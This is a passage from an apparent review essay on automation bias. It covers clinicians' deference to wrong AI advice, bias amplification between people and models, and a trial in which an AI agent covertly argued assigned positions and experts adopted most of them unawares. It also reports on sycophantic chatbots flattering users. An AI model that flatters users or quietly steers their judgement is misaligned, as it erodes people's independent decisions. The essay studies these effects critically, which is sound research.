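| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.57 | 57% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 | 72% |

The last two columns are rough estimates. They extend the calculation used for the recruiters, which assumes that a reader adopts a share w of the suggestions and judges the rest alone with accuracy p. Both w and p are assumed to be the same whether the suggestion is right or wrong. Accuracy is then w + (1 − w)p when the suggestion is right and (1 − w)p when it is wrong, so the difference is w.

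The radiologists' accuracy without the system has to be estimated because they never read the images without it, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes. The 60-point drop for inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If the estimates are about right, the harm and the help each account for roughly half of the drop. Inexperienced readers would then have rated 62% of the 40 images correctly with this very faulty system, compared with 49% alone. Very experienced readers would have gained nothing, rating 71% correctly with the system and 72% alone.

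The inexperienced readers had read mammograms for an average of five months and the very experienced readers for nearly 11 years, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The inexperienced readers gave the system's accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10 and their own ratings a 2. They were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high, which could lead to unnecessary biopsies in a clinic.

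### What a simulated system can show

The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level are susceptible to wrong advice, but it can't show how often wrong advice misleads them at work. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that a system wrong in 12 of 40 cases is far worse than those in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings.

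These conditions could have made the effect look larger or smaller. Radiologists might check more carefully in practice, when a patient could be harmed. But a system that is wrong on one image in a hundred gives them less reason to doubt it than one that is wrong on almost a third. The researchers also chose which images received wrong suggestions, whereas a real system probably fails more often on difficult images, where radiologists are also more likely to make mistakes.

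The harm from wrong advice also depends on how often the system gives it. If a wrong suggestion lowers a reader's accuracy by 30 percentage points, a system that is wrong on 30% of images causes 9 extra misreadings per 100 images. One that is wrong on 2% causes 0.6, and its correct suggestions could easily make up for that. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez describes, radiologists with a real AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

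Wrong automated advice has misled clinicians outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

An AI system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 39% with the AI and 71% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but unlike the experiment by Dratsch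 and colleagues, it compared the same readers with and without the AI.

### Written cases and language models

Experience gave much stronger protection against wrong advice in a simulation with radiology residents. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Half the estimates were wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their fourth and fifth years, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

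Those advanced residents resisted wrong advice better than radiologists with a decade of mammography experience did in the earlier experiment, probably because the task was easier. The residents read a description that already put the important findings into words, and the wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right ones. An advanced resident only had to notice that a low risk didn't fit the description of a malignant lump. The results are also imprecise because each group had only ten residents.

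Training clinicians to use AI may protect them from wrong advice sooner than years of experience would. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

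Physicians offered ChatGPT recommendations that contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians offered recommendations without errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The errors appeared in only half the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so making the advice optional did not prevent the harm.

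Every participant had taken the course, so the trial couldn't test whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the 14-point difference may have come from correct recommendations helping the control group.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes the missing comparison. In this simulation in Spain, 13 family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses in a random selection of the consultations. In the rest, it ran in the background and the doctor didn't see its output. The researchers inserted no errors because the assistant made enough of its own on these difficult cases.

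When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of cases if they could see its suggestions and 38.8% if they couldn't. So about 70% of the agreement with wrong advice might have occurred anyway, because the doctors and the assistant tended to make the same errors. The 17-point difference implies a weight of about 0.28 but was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

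Overall, the doctors did better with the assistant, listing the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The comparison favoured the assistant because doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Clinicians tend to follow wrong advice from people as well as from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labeled as AI advice.

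### A chatbot before the specialist visit

A large trial in working clinics seems to contradict these results. Tao, Zhou and colleagues randomised 2,069 patients of 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China (*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, 2026). Two-thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which wrote a report with their history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report in about 15 seconds, on the patient's phone, just before the consultation. For the other patients, the report gave only age and sex.

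The chatbot's report shortened the average consultation from 4.4 minutes to 3.1. But the researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell from the specialists' notes whether a patient had used the chatbot. They found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's output.

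The study is weaker evidence about wrong advice. The chatbot's reports disagreed with the specialists' notes in only 3% to 6% of cases, and in about another quarter to a third, the specialist had left the relevant note blank. When there was a note to compare, the two agreed more than nine times in ten, although matching any diagnosis the specialist had accepted as possible counted as agreement. If the chatbot mostly suggested what the specialist would have written anyway, the notes would look the same whether or not the specialist followed it. A test that pools all the notes could also miss a few patients whose diagnosis changed.

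Of the 111 specialists, 72 said the chatbot was useful for their decisions, and 63 of those named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. But these doctors could also question and examine the patient, which gave them the kind of independent information that helped the child welfare workers, whereas the radiologists had only the image and the suggestion.

### Underusing good advice and following bad advice

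In other experiments, clinicians gave AI advice too little weight. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI predictions, such as the probability that a patient had pneumonia. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but background information about the patient did. According to *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the radiologists knew that the probabilities were reliable, but many overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own.

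Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found something similar with written cases. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians were randomly assigned to work with or without GPT-4, and that their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't measure which.

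Giving an AI's advice moderate weight can lead to both underuse and overtrust. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of X-rays, a radiologist working alone is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. The radiologist adopts the AI's answer 40% of the time but can't tell when it is wrong. The radiologist's accuracy rises to 81%, well below the 90% that always following the AI would give. But on the X-rays the AI gets wrong, the radiologist's accuracy falls from 75% to 45%. The radiologist would therefore appear to underuse the AI in a study of all the X-rays, but to trust it too much in a study of only its mistakes.

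To avoid both problems, clinicians need to follow advice more when it is right, as the pathologists estimating tumour cells seemed to do. Simply raising or lowering their trust in the AI reduces one problem and worsens the other.

Agarwal and colleagues (latest version August 2026) found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own information, even when both came from the same image. Suppose pneumonia is as likely as not before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on it raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the AI has detected only the same shadow and also gives 80%, its prediction adds no information, and the probability should stay at 80%. A radiologist who counts the prediction as independent evidence multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. Even one who gives it half weight, by taking the square root of its odds, reaches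 8 to 1, or 89%.

Suppose the AI has also detected signs that the radiologist missed, and correctly gives a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by one-third and still favours pneumonia, at 57%. The same habits make this radiologist too confident when the AI agrees and too reluctant to change their mind when it disagrees.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist assisted by AI. This approach depends on identifying which cases the AI handles well. No radiologist would check the cases given to the AI, so any bias in its predictions would pass into the decisions.

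Confidence may help explain who makes which mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, suggests that people who are surer of their own assessment give the AI less weight. The inexperienced mammogram readers were at the other extreme, since they trusted the system and doubted themselves. Years of practice are a poor substitute for measuring confidence directly. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* and found that experience did not reliably predict how AI would affect a radiologist's performance.

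### Errors that fall on one kind of patient

Most of these studies tested isolated errors, such as a wrong rating for one woman or a missed cancer in another. A biased model instead repeats the same error for patients who share some characteristic.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this second kind of error with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI scores from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis. For three of the six, the scores came from a deliberately biased model.

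The trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, describes three versions of the bias, and each participant saw only one. The first version always gave a high score for pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The second did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third gave a high score for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. In each version, the scores for the other two diagnoses were normal.

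Without AI, participants made 73.0% of the diagnoses correctly. The standard model raised this by 2.9 points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). Only one of the three scores was biased, so accuracy on that diagnosis probably fell much further, by about 34 points if accuracy on the other two stayed the same. According to The Hospitalist, the loss was mainly in specificity, meaning that participants, like the model, tended to diagnose conditions the patients didn't have.

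The model clearly induced bias in the participants relative to their unaided judgements, but they probably dampened the model's own bias. Overall accuracy fell to 61.7%. It would have fallen to about 49% if the biased scores had always been wrong and participants had always followed them, assuming no change in the other two diagnoses.

Half the participants also saw explanations, which were heatmaps showing the parts of the X-ray that had most affected a score above 50. The researchers designed these to make the bias obvious. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how, for patients over 80, the map highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the heatmaps, 2.3 points less than without them. That difference was not significant, but its confidence interval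 (−2.7 to 7.2) leaves open the possibility that explanations prevented more than half of the harm.

The overall result combines all three versions, but only the age and weight versions tested bias about a kind of patient. The filter version was closer to a technical fault, such as a model that misreads images from one hospital's scanner. Clinicians may also have found the age and weight biases plausible, because pneumonia is common in old age and obesity raises the risk of heart failure. None of these trials built in a bias by race or sex, so they don't show whether clinicians would catch one.

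This kind of bias can be hard for a doctor to notice from a single patient's score. Sánchez describes a commercial algorithm, audited by Obermeyer and colleagues, that selected patients for extra care by using past spending as a measure of illness. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, predicting illness directly raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

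A medical model can also share its reviewers' biases, as the essay software trained on teachers' marks did. Before their trial, Tao and colleagues trained a second version of the chatbot on recordings of local consultations. In tests with simulated patients, this version copied the doctors' shortcuts and gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases that needed one.

Participants in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues saw the biased model's scores for only three patients and never learned the correct diagnoses during the survey. A hospital doctor might see hundreds of such scores and would have more chances to notice the bias, but also more time to adopt it themselves.

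## Repeated exposure: reviewers who learn the model's bias

Glickman and Sharot tested whether repeated advice changes people's own judgement in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. They mostly did this by recording each person's judgement of a case before showing them the advice on it.

### How a network enlarged a small bias

The first experiment had three stages. In the first stage, 50 people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. The researchers had blended the faces from sad and happy photographs, so they knew the right answers, and exactly half the sets were more sad. Participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a bias of 3 percentage points.

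The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65% of them as "more sad", so its bias was about five times as large as that in its training data. To find out why, they trained the same network on other sets of labels.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
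| True answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

A bias of 50 points means that the network answered "more sad" every time. When the labels are random, the faces give no information about them, so the network can do no better than always give the more common answer, which matches 53% of the labels. When the labels are nearly perfect, always giving that answer would be much less accurate than using the faces, so the network uses the faces instead.

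The participants' labels were in between. Suppose people call one kind of hard-to-read set "more sad" 53 times in 100. A network that always gives its best guess will call every such set "more sad", which turns a 3-point bias into a 50-point one. If 30% of the sets were this hard and the network's errors on the rest cancelled out, its overall bias would be 15 points.

This mechanism depends on the model having to choose between answers. Essay-marking software that predicts teachers' average mark, by contrast, removes the random variation in their marks but leaves their bias the same size. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that, even with yes/no labels, the increase varies with the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence and with the amount of training data. Bias increased mainly when the model could recognise a case's group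 more easily than the right answer. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) traced part of the increase to training methods that overrate weak clues when data are scarce. Developers can remove that part, but not all of the bias, without losing accuracy.

### First judgements that drift

In the third stage, 50 new participants judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged another 300 sets. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs 33% of the time.

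Participants also began to answer "more sad" more often before they saw the network's answer. They did so 50.7% of the time in the first block of 50 sets and 61.4% in the last. The average over all 300 sets was 56.3%. By the end, participants had moved about three-quarters of the way from their baseline to the network's rate of 65%.

In the averaging formula, the reviewer's own bias, b_H, can therefore drift towards the model's bias, b_M, while the weight of advice stays the same. Assuming participants switched a third of the time whichever way the network disagreed, the bias in their final answers rose from about 5.5 points in the first block to about 12.7 in the last. An auditor who tracked only how often participants switched would have missed this increase. The auditor would also have seen participants and the network disagree less often, and might have taken that as a sign that the network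 was reliable.

The drift also weakens the case for answer-first review. Recording a judgement before seeing the model's advice prevents that advice from influencing it, but the judgement can still be influenced by what the reviewer learned from the previous 300 pieces of advice.

### Human advisers and swapped labels

People did not increase the bias in the same way. Another 50 participants saw 100 answers from the first stage and then judged ten new sets alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not detectably different from the original 53%. When a further group saw these participants' answers as advice, the share of "more sad" among their own first answers hardly changed, from 50.6% before the advice to 51.5% with it.

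The human advice was less biased than the network's, but participants may also have trusted it less because it came from people. To separate these explanations, the researchers told some participants that the network's answers came from a person, and others that the human answers came from an AI.

| Source of the advice | Source participants were told | Answers changed after disagreement | First answers "more sad" |
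|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 61.4% (last block) |
| Network | Person | 17% | 55.3% (last block) |
| People | AI | 32% | 54.6% (last block) |
| People | Person | 11% | 51.5% (all blocks) |

Both the advice and whether it was labelled as human or AI affected the drift. Participants who thought the network was a person picked up about half as much bias as those who knew it was an AI. Those who thought the human answers came from an AI ended up about as biased as the answers themselves. The experiment doesn't rule out that people can teach each other a bias, because no human advisers were as biased as the network.

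### Accurate models also teach

A second experiment, with 120 participants, tested whether people also learn from good advice. Participants estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right, and worked with three programs in turn. One was always correct, one was biased and gave answers about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one was noisy, with errors as large as the biased program's but in both directions.

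The biased program raised the average bias of participants' own estimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The accurate program reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The noisy program had no detectable effect on bias or error, as one would expect if people learn patterns, because its errors were random.

In a follow-up where 50 people worked only with the biased program, the bias it induced averaged 5 points and grew by about a point per block. The average was a fifth of the program's own 25-point bias, a much smaller share than in the experiment with faces. Participants may have found it easier to doubt such a large error.

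Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had about equal measured influence. Asking reviewers whether a model has shifted their judgement is therefore unlikely to reveal a change.

The effect also extended to social judgements. When Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the pictures showed White men. Participants chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and 38% afterwards. There was no such increase in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead.

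### Errors that outlast the advice

Glickman and Sharot leave open how long a learned bias lasts. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens just after the advice stops. Their participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of dark and light cells, using a simple rule based on which colour was more common. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on every kind of image except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always misdiagnosed.

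People working alone misdiagnosed 5% to 7% of these images. In an experiment with 199 online volunteers, those with the AI misdiagnosed 35%, and they still misdiagnosed 18% after the researchers took it away. In another experiment, with 197 volunteers, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards. A little under half of the errors beyond those made by people working alone remained in the first experiment, and almost 90% in the second. It is unclear why the results differ so much.

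In the second of these experiments, half the volunteers did the task alone first, with an error rate of 7%. This did not protect them, and their error rate rose to 37% when they started getting the AI's advice. About four in five of all the volunteers in the experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes.

Vicente and Matute consider whether the errors last because people need time to start paying attention again or because they have learned a new rule from the AI. The pattern of errors favours the second explanation. In the second experiment, people who no longer had the AI's advice misdiagnosed only about 1% of the mirror-image samples, which had 60% dark cells, though inattention should have caused mistakes on those too. They also tended to repeat the AI's error on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which it had never advised them.

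Vicente and Matute (2026) found the effect again in a preregistered experiment with 243 people, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. After the AI stopped, people who had used it without a warning got 24% of the affected images wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Users who had read a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes got 15% wrong, but the difference from 24% was not statistically significant. While the AI was still on, the warning made almost no difference.

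These results make it harder to use the reviewer alone as a baseline. An employer that switched off its model for a day to see how its staff decide without it would be measuring people whose judgment the model had already influenced.

Something similar may have happened at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, though with a better outcome. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* describes a silent trial, in which researchers run a model on current patients without using its output in their care. A clinician named Rickard began to anticipate the model's predictions. Over three years, she went from sending 80% of children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, for invasive scans to sending 58%. She was only one clinician, and there was no comparison group, so the model may not have caused the change. But if it did, even a trial designed to keep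 a model out of patients' care can alter the human baseline.

### From reviewers back to the model

Glickman and Sharot traced the bias from people to a network and then to new people. An organisation that retrains its model on its reviewers' decisions would pass the bias back to the model and then to reviewers again.

A rough calculation shows when the bias would grow. Training multiplied the participants' bias by about 5, and new participants eventually took on about three-quarters of the network's bias. Each full round would therefore multiply the bias by about 3.75 (5 × 0.75), until the network gave the same answer almost every time. With nearly perfect labels, training left the bias unchanged, so each round would multiply it by 0.75, and a bias of 3 points would shrink to 2.3 and then 1.7. The calculation assumes that each round brings in new, unbiased reviewers and that the labels stay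 equally noisy.

So even though noise in reviewers' decisions averages out across cases, it can turn a slight bias into a large one if the organisation trains a yes/no model on those decisions. The feedback loop is even more direct when people make the training labels by checking a model's own output. *Bias in the Loop* gave this kind of task to 2,784 participants.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies models whose outputs enter the training data for their successors. Retraining can make a model both more useful and more biased. The paper also derives limits on how far the bias can grow if the model stays well calibrated, and its experiments suggest that models that sample their answers are often more stable. In the example of the hard-to-read faces, a network that sampled would answer "more sad" 53% of the time instead of always. This would keep the bias at 3 points, but the network would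 match people's labels slightly less often.

### Flattering advice that moderated people's choices

One large experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. About 1,500 participants each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give to a stranger or how to invest savings. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

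The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, reducing the gap between their final choices by 0.22 standard deviations, from 1.03 without the chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected such a chatbot to push the two sides further apart. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors became slightly smaller.

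The averaging formula suggests why. If a chatbot leans the user's way but less strongly, moving towards its position makes the user more moderate. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the chatbot also raised points users had neglected, which would mostly have been points against their leaning. When they made the chatbot more flattering, so that 77% of its considerations supported the user, it no longer brought the two sides significantly closer together.

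This result is compatible with the drift that Glickman and Sharot found, because the two experiments tested different kinds of bias. Glickman and Sharot's network was biased towards "more sad" whoever was using it, while the chatbot's bias depended on the user. A bias that moves everyone the same way also wouldn't change the measure of polarisation. If a chatbot had persuaded both sides to give 50 cents more to the stranger, the gap between them would have stayed the same.

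The length of exposure also differed. Participants talked to a chatbot about six or seven unrelated decisions, so they had little chance to learn a pattern from it. In the experiment with faces, there was almost no drift in the first 50 trials either. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend over the ten decisions, but that is weak evidence about a reviewer who handles the same kind of case every day.

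In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) report four experiments in which character descriptions from GPT-3.5 strengthened people's gender stereotypes when the descriptions were stereotypical and reversed them when they went against the stereotype. This result counts against the claim that any biased AI will strengthen the biases people already have.

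Flattery may do more harm when people have a personal stake in being right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), participants discussed conflicts from their own lives with a sycophantic AI. They became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A reviewer who has to defend an earlier decision may be more like these participants than like someone choosing how much to give a stranger.

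## Expert analysts working with an AI agent

Most of the reviewers described so far judged a finished piece of advice, such as a score, a diagnosis or a suggested mark. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and drafting a report on the results. A person working with an agent gets its advice throughout the task, often on choices with no single right answer.

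In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a randomised trial of expert analysts working with its agent, Claude Code. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of policies or treatments. People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026).

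### A farm programme and five coin flips

The participants had to assess a subsidised advisory service at Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had joined the service. The board would support the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board had not defined productivity. Each participant therefore had to make four analytical choices before recommending whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the researchers' diagram of the options.

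| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | crop yield per hectare | yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | compare changes before and after farms enrolled | compare farms directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | enrolled farms | the full membership |
| Weighting | every farm counts equally | bigger producers count more |

Both options were defensible in every row, but each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The choices could therefore easily move the result across the board's threshold.

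A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured for each participant in each of the five decisions. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that no participant guessed the agent had been assigned a side.

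### How often the analysts followed the coin

On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. As with the mammogram readers, the weight of advice is how often participants chose an option when the agent favoured it, minus how often they chose it when the agent favoured the other. Herdağdelen and colleagues measured a difference of 72 percentage points, so the weight was about 0.72, close to that of the résumé screeners who saw severely biased advice.

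The coin flip makes this a clean test of pass-through. An analyst and an ordinary agent might agree because both rely on the same standard methods, just as the Spanish family doctors often made the diagnostic assistant's mistakes without seeing its suggestions. But the coin flip is unrelated to an analyst's training or the farm data, so the 72-point difference must come from the agent.

The trial had no randomly assigned group without an agent, so it can't show exactly how far participants moved from what they would have chosen alone. But the two rates were 72 points apart, so at least one must be 36 points or more from the unaided rate, and the agent must have changed many choices.

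In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one, and many participants probably had no view at that point. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. The agent's disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points, which implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed with them. Having a view first therefore gave limited protection. However, participants chose when to state a view, so this result doesn't test procedures that require reviewers to commit first.

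The agent's lean had a smaller effect on the recommendation itself (17 points), and this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Its effect on whether participants recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate was also not significant (23 points, p = 0.110). Both figures are imprecise because each person made only one recommendation.

Even if the direct effect was small, the agent could have shaped the recommendations through the earlier choices. Suppose one set of choices gives an estimated gain of 6% and another gives 1%. An analyst who arrives at 6% will probably recommend a rollout, whatever the agent then favours. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent leaned towards in the four analytical choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

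Anthropic found in a separate analysis of Claude Code use that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. At Greenfields, the decisions about how to run the analysis largely determined what the board would hear, so this division of labour was not as safe as it sounds.

### Deference without a mistake

None of this shows that the participants were wrong to defer. Studies of overreliance usually count how often people accept wrong advice, and here neither option was wrong. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and an analyst with no strong reason to prefer yield per hectare lost nothing obvious by accepting it. The agent also gave honest arguments, so some participants may have found them convincing.

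However, the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and participants often didn't ask. A board reading the final report would have taken it as an expert's independent judgement, even though coin flips had decided much of its content.

The analysts' explanations would not have alerted the board. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, even though most could accurately recall what they had chosen.

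This is weaker evidence that people were unaware of the influence than it seems, because an analyst who has to justify a statistical method will normally give a statistical reason rather than say who suggested it. Still, people can misjudge what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents with years of experience anchored on manipulated listing prices as strongly as students did. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

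### The sample and the late registration

The participants had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis, so some of them were arguably not experts. Experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, although with 50 participants the study could detect only large differences between subgroups.

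The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could have influenced the plan. This matters most for borderline findings, and the researchers reported their two borderline results as non-significant. The effects of 72 and 53 points are too large for this to be a serious worry.

A bigger limitation is that the agent had instructions to take sides. An ordinary agent might argue less forcefully, which would reduce its influence. It might also make the same choices without mentioning them, leaving the analyst nothing to disagree with. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, so other kinds of expert work could give quite different figures.

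### Analysts who chose to work without the agent

The researchers had recruited 61 people, 11 of whom chose not to use the agent. According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of the analyses made without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those made with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

These percentages correspond to about 6 people out of 11 and 3 out of 50. The gap is large, but it does not measure the agent's effect, because participants chose whether to use the agent. Those who declined may have been less practised with modern tools or less skilled at this kind of analysis, and might have made more errors even with the agent. To measure its effect, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some participants to work without it.

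If the agent did prevent errors, an employer would face the same trade-off as the school whose software made marks more accurate on average but added a bias. The agent could remove coding mistakes and still determine which measure of productivity the analyst used.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), a smaller study, suggests that errors also depend on how people use an agent. In it, 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. Expertise probably helped here because an expert can recognise an invalid solution. It did not detectably help at Greenfields, probably because the choices there were defensible and so contained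 no clear error for an expert to catch.

### One default in many analyses

The coin flips pushed different analysts in different directions, so they acted as noise that would largely cancel in an average of all 50 reports. If every analyst's agent favoured the same options, the same deference would produce bias.

Agents seem to have default choices. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five two-way choices allow 32 combinations, so random picks would produce any particular one about 3% of the time.

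A shared default could narrow the range of analyses. The four analytical choices can be combined in 16 ways. As a rough estimate, if the choices were independent and unaided analysts chose each option half the time, about 6% of them would use any given combination. If they instead followed a shared default on 86% of choices, about 55% (0.86⁴) would run the same analysis.

Someone who read ten such reports that agreed might mistake one agent's default for ten independent judgements. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety. Committee members who had all consulted the same agent would also cast correlated votes. A shared default may be the better option, but readers would no longer be able to use disagreement between analysts to see how much a result depends on the method.

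The default may also depend on the topic. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed the same medical evidence under different descriptions. The share reaching a given conclusion was 88 percentage points higher when the description fitted prior beliefs about the exposure, as with alcohol, than when it went against them. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified the variables that came after the exposure, which an analyst should not adjust for when estimating its total effect. Precise instructions therefore help, but only a user who already knows the right analysis can give them, and a user who shares the prior belief may see no reason to.

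### Proposed remedies

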